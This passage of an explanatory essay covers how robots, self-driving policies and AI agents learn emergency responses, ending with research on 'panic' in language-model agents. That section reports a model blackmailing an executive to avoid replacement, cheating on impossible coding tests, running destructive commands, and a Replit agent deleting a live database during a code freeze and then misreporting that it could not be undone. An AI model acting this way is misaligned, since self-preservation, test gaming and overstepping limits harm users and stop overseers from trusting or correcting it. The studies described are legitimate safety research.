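| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, no corrections | About 50% more successes per hour; success rate above 90% |
| Boxes | Two rounds of 600, plus 360 with corrections in each | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600, no corrections | 97% success from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed |
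| Espresso, and varied laundry | Attempts and corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |

Amin and colleagues also tried weighted cloning (the kind described above) on the T-shirts and shorts, using the same data. It had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

Only part of this is strictly offline. The initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and no new trials, and each later round used a fixed batch of data. Between rounds, however, the robots made new attempts while people labelled the results, reset the scene and sometimes intervened. The gains on espresso and varied laundry were measured against a model that had already had the offline training and further demonstrations, so they came from practice. Amin and colleagues report that the offline stage also improved on ordinary imitation, but the largest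 improvements came later.

Practice also makes up for a limitation in the value estimates. They predict how well the recorded mixture of people and earlier policies would do from a given situation, rather than how well the best available choices would do. This avoids overrating untried actions but loses most of the benefit of stitching together good parts of different attempts. Kumar and colleagues found that methods that improve only once on the recorded behaviour did significantly worse on Atari than full offline reinforcement learning. RECAP improves once, collects new attempts and improves again. This works well for T-shirts, but developers cannot let a car fail 600 times in front of a real pedestrian.

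Human corrections would need more care in a car. RECAP labels every correction as positive, regardless of the outcome, so, like DAgger, it would teach the car to copy a driver's late or weak braking.

Value estimates can also be wrong. *SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP's value network scores the same recordings it was trained on, so it may have partly memorised them. In a test of plugging in a network cable, a version that reduces this problem and smooths the estimates succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 of 25 for standard RECAP.

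In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data, but it learns online. The following month, in *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a general model on demonstrations, failures and the attempts that π\*0.6 had made while practising. They labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. When the model is used, its instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes and a time shorter than those of 85% of the recorded attempts.

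This is imitation learning, and outcomes affect training only through the labels. Even so, the general model roughly matched the specialised versions of π\*0.6 on laundry, espresso and boxes, and had higher hourly throughput on boxes and varied laundry. It did worse on all of these tasks when Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training. The model still needs good examples, even with labels. If every recorded emergency stop deserves a 2, a model told to perform one at quality 5 has had no chance to learn how.

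*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses failures to choose what robots practise. It takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trains on those moments more often. It never copies the failed actions. With 96 robots sharing their experience, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This method again learns from new attempts, and it depends on at least one robot having succeeded in a similar situation.

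### Slips, drops and falls

Most of these tasks test whether a robot works reliably, not whether it copes when something suddenly goes wrong. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, distinguishes the two. Weighted cloning and RECAP-style labels made the folding cleaner, but the original demonstrations were a poor source of recovery behaviour because they contained no failures or recoveries. Adding successful attempts made the robot more reliable but did not teach it to rescue a fold that had gone wrong.

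To supply the missing examples of recovery, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, disturbed robots on purpose, for example by making an object slip or moving it, and recorded people steering the robots back to success. The policy then learned from a fixed set of successes, failures and recoveries, so the method is closer to strictly offline learning than π\*0.6 is.

Adding raw recordings of recoveries to the demonstrations made the policy perform worse. In towel-folding trials without any disturbance, a policy cloned from successes alone succeeded in 4 of 10, and one that also copied the recoveries succeeded in none. Each recovery recording starts with a mistake, so the policy learned to make the mistake as well as correct it.

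Liufu and colleagues dealt with this by labelling movements that led into trouble as 0 and movements that led out of it as 1. When someone disturbed the robot, the policy trained with these labels folded the towel in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for a policy trained on the same recordings without them. If the labels had no effect, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in 30, so the result is good but not conclusive evidence that the labels mattered.

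Liufu and colleagues also tested the offline part of RECAP on towel folding and pouring water, with 100 recovery recordings for each task. Under disturbance, it succeeded in 60% of trials and their own method in 65%, compared with 20% for a policy trained only on successes. With half as many recordings, RECAP succeeded in 30%. The number of good recoveries in the data seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two methods. They say they tested only types of failure that the training data covered.

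A robot that drops an object can usually try again, but a robot that is falling over has little time to respond. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot model that learned to stand up after a fall by playing football against earlier versions of itself in a simulator, not from recorded outcomes. Learning to get up safely is also easier than learning safely to avoid falling on someone.

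There is even less evidence about contact with people. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that AsyncVLA, a navigation system, reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. AsyncVLA combines a large remote model with a small one on the robot to cope with slow communication, so its result reflects responding faster to what it sees more than any learning from past collisions.

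## Training toward a stated objective

A system can learn a better emergency response from recorded outcomes only if someone in the recordings responded that way. Designers can avoid needing such an example by writing down the objective themselves. They can turn it into a fixed rule that overrides the policy, add it as a reward during imitation training, or train the system on that objective alone in a simulator. The emergency response then depends on what the written objective includes and omits.

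### A rule for the gap ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

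The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*_f. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*ₘₐₓ, while the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*ₘᵢₙ, the deceleration it guarantees. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

In the French trailer test, both vehicles were travelling at 19.4 m/s, 17 m apart. A car following a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² might have a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². For that car, the formula gives a minimum gap of 9.7 + 0.25 + 34.7 − 23.5, or about 21 m, so 17 m is too close even though it responds twice as fast as the median driver did.

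If the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder after its response time. Engineers can use the rule to check a learned policy, whatever the policy copied from people. If the assumptions hold and every car obeys the rule, no car runs into the one ahead.

The minimum gap depends mostly on the assumptions, though. It shrinks to 12 m with guaranteed braking of 8 m/s² and grows to 38 m with 4 m/s². Other drivers will keep filling the gap if the assumption is cautious, but a bolder assumption relies on braking that a wet road may not allow.

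### Emergency braking and false alarms

*Automatic emergency braking* is the most widespread rule of this kind. The system estimates whether a collision is imminent and brakes if the driver hasn't. In the United States, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it voluntarily, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

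A 2024 federal standard sets performance requirements for automatic emergency braking, beyond requiring that cars have it. According to the trade publication SEMA News' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

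In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and found it odd because the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explained in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* when the plan first surfaced in the spring.

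Automatic braking is hard at high speeds because the system has to commit early. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking 1.7 s before it would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle. A driver can still avoid the vehicle by steering 0.9 s before impact, moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s². In the 0.8 s between those points, the system must brake for a vehicle even though an attentive driver may be about to steer around it.

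Real emergencies are also rare compared with situations that resemble them. Suppose a car meets one emergency every 100,000 km, and every 10 km it meets a pedestrian who walks quickly up to the kerb and stops. If the system brakes hard for just 0.1% of those pedestrians, it makes ten false stops for each real emergency, each of which could cause a rear-end crash.

Waiting helps the system tell the two apart. In the worked example of the pedestrian at 20 metres, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² could watch for 0.66 s and still stop in time. A delay that would count as a fault in a driver can be a sensible design choice if the system uses the time to check what it has seen.

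### Adding a reward to imitation

A rule that overrides a policy does not change the policy's learned behaviour. Two early projects tried to change that behaviour by combining imitation with a reward.

Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) observed in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* that a small change in a dangerous situation can require a completely different response. If an oncoming car is slightly faster, a driver turning across its path has to stop instead of going. A single network trained by imitation tends to change its response gradually where an abrupt change is needed. So they trained one policy to imitate aggressive driving and another to imitate timid driving, then used reinforcement learning only to switch between them. The reward was a small penalty for each moment of the trip and a very large one for a collision.

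The tests used five simulated driving scenarios, including a car ahead that stops abruptly and an oncoming car that cuts into the lane. The switching policy collided less often than a policy that imitated both styles at once, and about as often as the timid policy, but it finished sooner than both. It learned to be timid near the danger and aggressive elsewhere. The policy that imitated both styles learned a mild version of one or the other, but not when to use each.

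Cao and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about human driving, because the demonstrations came from hand-written rules in four scenarios and from a single driver in the fifth. Their method switches between two driving styles, so it can't brake harder than the harder-braking one. The switching they observed also depended partly on how they weighted time against collisions, which they chose so that the policy could not simply stick to one style.

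Lu and colleagues worked at a much larger scale in 2022, with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward covered only the distance to other vehicles and to the road edge, and imitation had to supply the rest. A separate model ranked ten-second segments by how likely Waymo's planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. These are the results after training on the hardest 10%:

| Training signal | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the recording |
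| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation inside a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

A failure is a collision or leaving the road. The study's well-known 38% reduction in failures on hard segments compares a rate of 2.6% for the combined method with 4.2% for the better of the two imitation methods. On ordinary driving, the combined method had no advantage over that imitation method. It also covered less ground, so slower driving may explain part of the improvement on hard segments.

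The reward-only policy swerved and accelerated abruptly because nothing in its objective discouraged that. The combined policy also failed in some cases. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another vehicle ran into it after it had departed from the recorded path. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that slowed down where the human had not could be hit from behind. Real drivers would avoid some of those crashes, though perhaps not all.

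Another way to bring in an objective is to rewrite the demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022) kept the recorded paths but recalculated the speeds with a formula that holds a driver's perceived risk below a threshold, then trained an imitation policy on the result. The same principle applies to the constant-braking examples that fixed much of ReCogDrive's failure to brake.

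### Driving with no human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. They used *self-play*, in which copies of the same network control every road user and learn from one another. Up to 150 copies shared each simulated town. In total, the copies drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

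The reward has nine terms. The simulator draws many of the weights at random for each road user and gives them to the network as an input, so one network learns both reckless and careful styles:

| Term | What it covers | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | Hitting anyone | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Road edge | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
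| Red light | Crossing the line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Acceleration above 3 m/s², or sudden changes in it | 0 to 0.1 per step for each |
| Lane, forward motion, reversing, time | Orderly driving without dawdling | Small |

To create emergencies, the simulator had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The network couldn't identify these drivers.

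Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, which starts from real recorded scenes, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best specialised system. In simulation, set to its most careful style and surrounded by copies of itself, it drove 3 million km between incidents. People in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with other people and have to judge the positions and speeds of surrounding cars by eye. The simulated cars received this information directly.

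The benchmark scores are weak evidence about emergency responses. In the CARLA simulator, 20% of the policy's recorded infractions involved a pedestrian or cyclist darting into the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat these as a limitation of the benchmark, because the people who dart out never react to the car, and preventing the crashes would mean tailoring the policy to that one scenario. That is a fair reason not to count them against general driving skill, but they are the cases that matter most for judging how a car responds when a child runs into the road.

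The training simulator also capped braking at 5 m/s², so the policy could not learn the 8 m/s² stop that saves the pedestrian in the worked case. At 5 m/s², a car travelling at 13.4 m/s needs 18 m to stop. To miss the pedestrian 20 m away, it would have to be braking fully within 0.15 s, but the policy made one decision every 0.3 s in training.

On a Waymo test that measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, the policy scored 0.62, while the recorded driving itself scores 0.72. This gap is larger than it looks, because cars that never move score 0.50. The best imitation entry in the comparison scored 0.66. The policy was least human in its choice of speed, where it scored 0.26 and the recordings 0.56.

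Later work suggests that neither the enormous scale nor the self-play is essential. *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with simple rewards and a thousandth of the simulated experience. *DriveZero* (2026) trained up to eleven copies of a car at once and found no consistent benefit over training a single car.

Getting this to work isn't straightforward, however. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, rebuilt the approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put a car on the road. On one CARLA benchmark their stronger network scored 29, compared with 93 for Apple's. It was about a tenth of the size and had 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, so its score isn't a fair test of the idea and is less informative than its mistakes.

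### What the reward left out

The Tartu simulator penalises a car for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and go through on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues found this manoeuvre in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others arose because two simulators define a violation differently.

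Other faults came from omissions in the reward. It included nothing for stopping at stop signs, partly because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs, and the policy stopped only when another vehicle was coming. It created a dangerous situation in 14% of 117 stop-sign violations. When a pedestrian was already on a crossing, the car drove across in front of them in 15% of trials. The reward did not penalise this because no collision occurred.

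An optimised policy also exploits errors in the simulator. In early versions, the Tartu cars took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre could hold, until the researchers limited the simulated grip. An emergency manoeuvre uses all the available grip, so a car trained with such an error could learn to rely on a swerve that would make a real car spin.

Designers can sometimes anticipate an exploit. Training discounts later rewards, so each step a policy spends waiting at a red light reduces the value of the rewards it expects afterwards. At Apple's discount of 0.1% per 0.3 s step, a 60 s wait reduces that value by 18%. If the value is 10, the loss is 1.8, which is more than the largest red-light penalty, so the policy does better by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights in training to 10 s or less, which reduces the loss to about 0.3. The policy never learned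 that running a light could be worthwhile, and it later waited at much longer red lights.

The collision penalty takes too little account of severity, which matters more in emergencies. At the highest weight, the penalty is 4.1 for hitting someone at 11.3 m/s and 3.6 at 6.4 m/s. The slower impact has a third of the energy, but its penalty is only 12% lower. The penalty is also the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a car. This reward therefore trains a policy to avoid crashes but does little to train it to make unavoidable ones less severe.

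A reward may also be sound but irrelevant to emergencies. For example, ReCogDrive's reward-based training stage raised its driving score, but its reactions to sudden hazards weakened.

### A small change of weight

Even an objective that lists every outcome to avoid needs weights, and the choice of manoeuvre can depend on those weights in ways nobody intended. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead on a wet road, where the car can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s² in any direction. The car takes 0.5 s to react, which leaves 13.3 m. If it brakes, it hits the pedestrian at 6.8 m/s (15 mph), with about a 9% risk of serious injury in the insurance institute's figures. If it swerves, it moves 2.5 m sideways and misses the pedestrian. But if there is a 30% chance that a cyclist is in the next lane, and a 40% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist who is there, swerving carries a 12% risk of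 serious injury.

Let the objective charge 100 times the probability of injury, plus 1 for each unit of discomfort, plus a weight *w* for each unit of lost progress. Braking causes one unit of discomfort and one of lost progress. Swerving out and back causes two units of discomfort, and the car keeps moving:

| | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *w* = 3.9 | 9 + 1 + 3.9 = 13.9 | 12 + 2 + 0 = 14.0 | Brake |
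| *w* = 4.1 | 9 + 1 + 4.1 = 14.1 | 12 + 2 + 0 = 14.0 | Swerve |

A 5% increase in the weight on progress sends the car into the cyclist's lane and raises the risk of serious injury by a third. An engineer might make that change because the car hesitates too long at roundabouts, without thinking about swerving.

Engineers tune the weights until ordinary driving looks acceptable, but ordinary driving provides almost no information about how many minutes of delay an injury is worth. The weights may therefore be wrong, and one choice could be much worse than the other even at the switching point, where the stated objective gives them nearly equal totals.

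Ranking harm strictly above progress removes this problem, but driving always carries some risk, so a car that puts any reduction in risk ahead of any progress will stay parked. A more workable version ignores progress only once the probability of a collision passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and who may set such numbers is a question of legitimacy as much as engineering.

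Weights also had an effect in the Tartu simulations, where Sisask and colleagues gave each car a collision weight between 0 and 1. About 19% of pairs of cars include at least one with a weight below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The comfort penalty, which can reach 0.01 for each tenth of a second of hard braking, may partly explain this. A full stop from 13.4 m/s takes 3.4 s at the simulator's limit of 4 m/s², so the penalty for braking can reach 0.34. The penalty for hitting another car at full speed with a collision weight of 0.1 is 0.23, so for drivers with weights this low, the penalty for crashing could be smaller than the penalty for braking.

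### Putting a little human data back

Self-play can also produce habits that work with copies of the same policy but fail with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with human drivers. It addresses this by rewarding policies during self-play for matching a large model of human driving.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that a small amount of human driving is enough. Their reward is as simple as possible, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first cloned a policy τ from a few recordings, then trained a new policy π by self-play while minimising

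$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The second term is a penalty that grows when π assigns low probability to an action the cloned policy would probably take, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

In tests among recorded human traffic, adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of data caused collisions in 1.6%. The car also waited for others where the pure self-play policy had squeezed through narrow gaps. However, it left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. The test was also limited because the recorded drivers could not react to the car.

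This method teaches the system to drive mainly through reward and uses imitation to keep its driving style humanlike, whereas the work at Waymo relied mostly on imitation and used reward to correct the result.

If safety-critical moments make up 0.03% of driving, those 30 minutes of human data contain about half a second of them, so the car is unlikely to learn slow or weak braking from the data. But the penalty applies in every situation the car reaches, including emergencies, where a policy cloned from calm driving would probably carry on as normal. The penalty could therefore discourage hard braking. Fading it out when a collision is near would avoid this, but the designers would have to define how near a collision must be.

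### Reading the objective off behaviour

When weights are hard to choose, designers can try to infer them from what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for the reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Designers could then train a car to achieve what drivers were trying to achieve, without copying their delays and weak braking.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an observer cannot infer what a person wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is how the person turns wants into actions, faults included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R* from it.

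Take the driver who held speed for 1.0 s, braked at 4 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. These explanations all fit:

- The driver wanted to avoid the pedestrian and was slow and hesitant.
- The driver planned perfectly and wanted to do exactly what happened.
- The driver wanted nothing in particular and acted from fixed habit.
- The driver wanted the opposite of what happened and always chose the worst way to get it.

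More recordings don't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit every action in every situation. Any reward can be paired with a planner that would produce the observed behaviour.

The main result of the proof is that choosing the simplest explanation of the driver's behaviour does not reveal the driver's real aims. A full account of the driver's real aims and faults is enough to calculate the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code then produce the explanation that the driver wanted to do exactly what they did. This absurd explanation is therefore never much more complicated than the true one, and is probably simpler, since human faults take a lot of describing. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. A machine that adopted the reversed reward would do as badly as possible by the driver's real aims.

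Engineers can get around the proof by adding an assumption about people that the recordings don't contain. Some such assumptions are easy to accept. Hardly anyone wants to hit a pedestrian, and in a simulator experiment the researchers know the task they set. Laboratory measurements can establish that moving a foot to the brake takes about 0.3 s, so engineers don't need to explain that part of the delay as a preference. They can also ask drivers afterwards what they wish they had done, assuming that a calm judgement reflects their aims better than a rushed action.

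A common mathematical assumption is that people choose better actions more often but make random mistakes:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)}$$

A high β means few mistakes. The formula works if errors are scattered, but it treats a shared bias as a preference. If 90 of 100 drivers brake too lightly and 10 brake hard, the formula gives light braking a reward ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β, higher than hard braking. A car that maximises this reward will brake lightly every time, just as a cloned policy would if it always took the most common action.

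In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) modelled human mistakes as systematic rather than random. Their model uses cumulative prospect theory, a description of risky choice from behavioural economics, in which losses count for more than equal gains and people overweight small probabilities. They compared it with the random-mistake model on choices such as whether to stop or accelerate at a light that may turn red. Their model better predicted people's choices when people did not choose the option with the highest expected reward.

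The choice of model changes what a car would learn. Suppose a driver is exactly undecided between stopping at an amber light, which would delay them, and going through with a 5% chance of a crash. If the driver weighs that 5% accurately, they must consider a crash 20 times as bad as the delay. With the probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992, the driver treats 5% as if it were 11%, and the same indecision implies that they consider a crash only 9 times as bad. Observing more such drivers can't settle which figure is right. Offering them different odds would help, but only once the engineer has decided what form their errors may take.

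Kwon and colleagues wanted robots to predict what people will do, which doesn't require separating people's aims from their errors. The distinction matters when a car has to act on someone's behalf. Overweighting a 5% risk looks like an error that the car should correct. A stronger dislike of losses could also be an error, or it could be a preference that the passenger would want the car to respect.

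An engineer can safely assume that drivers in an emergency want to avoid the collision, which is enough to justify braking sooner and harder when the road behind is clear. But the recordings don't show how much risk to a cyclist a driver would accept to spare a pedestrian, because a driver who braked and stayed in lane may have been protecting the cyclist or may never have thought of steering.

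## Panic and overconfidence in software agents

The first stage in training a language model, *pretraining*, is behaviour cloning applied to text. The network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of mostly human writing, including writing by and about people who were frightened, desperate or overconfident. In later stages, called *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant or a software agent and reward it for good answers and finished tasks. An agent that behaves like a panicking person might have learned this from human writing, or post-training might have rewarded something that led to it.

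Software agents rarely face a physical deadline, but the text they work from can describe one. It can also describe a string of failures or an angry boss. In human writing, people in these situations often behave badly.

### Low health in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) briefly describes "Agent Panic" in an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that was playing *Pokémon Blue*, a game that mostly waits for the player's next move. When its team's health ran low, the agent repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and for stretches of play it stopped using its pathfinder, a tool for planning routes. This happened often enough for viewers of the live stream to notice.

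This is an observation, not an experiment. The report doesn't count the episodes or compare them with periods when health was high. Low health also tends to come in the hardest parts of the game, where the agent might have played badly anyway. Wanting to heal a weak team is also sensible.

Repetition is another possible explanation. The agent's recent actions and summaries of earlier play stay in the text it works from, so one urgent sentence makes a similar sentence more likely. The same report describes false beliefs that got into the agent's goals and summaries and took a very long time to correct. Someone could test whether low health was the cause by changing only the health figures at a fixed point in the game and counting how often the agent used the pathfinder.

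### Patterns for desperation and calm

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. If *h̄*ₑ is the average activity over the stories for emotion *e*, the pattern for that emotion is

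$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

The subtraction removed what all the stories had in common. The researchers also removed the main ways activity varied on emotionally neutral text.

The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and only the dose changed between versions. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

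Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, traces the patterns to pretraining, because representing desperation helps a model predict what a desperate character does next. Post-training changed how strongly the patterns respond, for example by strengthening "gloomy" and weakening "exasperated".

To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the network's activity while it generates text:

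$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_e$$

A positive α strengthens the emotion's pattern and a negative α weakens it.

In one set of tests, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned about having only seven minutes left. Strengthening that pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rates as 72% with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% with the opposite steering. These tests used an early, unreleased version of the model, and Anthropic reports that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

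In another set of experiments, the model was asked to write code to meet impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers within an unachievable time limit. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering the model towards desperation increased this kind of cheating, and steering it towards calm reduced it.

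When researchers weakened the model's "calm" pattern, it cheated more and its text filled with capital letters and outbursts. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. People who check an agent's text for signs of panic could therefore miss this kind of cheating.

These experiments show that the patterns can cause bad behaviour, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Steering can make a pattern stronger than it would normally be, and the blackmail scenario gave the model both a motive and the means.

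The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross also doubt that the patterns work like emotions. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but each pass through a language model has the same structure whatever the text is about. They think the study found learned concepts of emotions, which influence the output as any other part of the context would. If so, a model may imitate a desperate person's choices without the bodily changes that hurry people, and the imitation would still be a problem for anyone who relies on the agent.

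### Urgent messages to small models

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) varied the messages sent to a model instead of its internal activity. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model, four impossible coding tasks, followed by feedback in one of eight tones, and then searched its final answers for words that suggest a shortcut, such as "hardcode". These words appeared in 11 of 20 runs after feedback that applied pressure, 3 of 20 after urgent feedback and none of 20 after calm feedback.

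The result for pressure is weak evidence about panic, because the pressure message described a shortcut as acceptable. It also contained the phrases "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", both of which Usman counted as signs of a shortcut, so a model that merely repeated the message would have been scored as cheating.

The urgent message, which described an outage that was costing users every minute, is a better test. But a difference of 3 to 0 would occur about one time in nine even if urgency had no effect. The code differed more clearly. It passed every hidden test in 8 of 20 urgent runs and 1 of 20 calm ones. Because the tasks were impossible, code that passed must almost always have broken a stated rule. However, the calm message explained that the task was impossible and asked for a truthful answer, while the urgent message asked for something that worked. The model may have been responding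 to these instructions rather than to the tone.

### When calm makes an agent reckless

Anthropic's tests on a later model suggest that a calmer agent is not necessarily safer, even if desperation causes bad behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, describes a search for the causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question. Researchers took records of real coding sessions, cut them off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from there, with and without steering.

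Strengthening the "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotion patterns made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and do less damage. Without such steering, positive emotion patterns were also stronger than usual, on average, just before a destructive action.

The two sets of results can both be right. To cheat on an impossible task, an agent has to think of a way to do it, and desperation may push it to look for one. But an agent can usually run a destructive command without a plan, just by failing to stop and consider the risk. In the earlier blackmail tests, too, weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more likely.

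The destructive agents therefore behaved more like a driver who hasn't noticed the danger than one who panics. The results also partly answer Goldenberg and Gross, because the patterns changed how much the model deliberated as well as what it wrote.

### The agent that "panicked"

The best-known case of supposed panic is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change. When he questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (Tom's Hardware). According to Fortune (2025), it said empty query results had caused the panic.

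The model generated that reply after the event, when asked what went wrong. People who have just made a disastrous mistake often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing would probably write the same, whatever had caused the deletion.

The agent also incorrectly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. This claim was easier to check, and The Stack found that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes. Because the agent was wrong about the product it was running on, its account of its own internal state is not reliable evidence. Recordings of the neural network's activity during the deletion would be better.

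Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested a more ordinary explanation for the Replit incident, that development work and the live site shared a database. They rebuilt this and other reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. In the Replit reconstruction, an agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests ran against the live database. In the control, the tests used a temporary database.

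Current models wiped the live data in about half the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 control runs. The rules for rebuilding incidents prohibited adding any pressure that was not in the original report. A shared database is therefore enough to explain a deletion like this one, although the test can't rule out other contributing causes in July 2025. Replit's own fix was to separate development databases from live ones.

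Across 108 such reconstructions, agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. In 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task.

### A deletion with a better record

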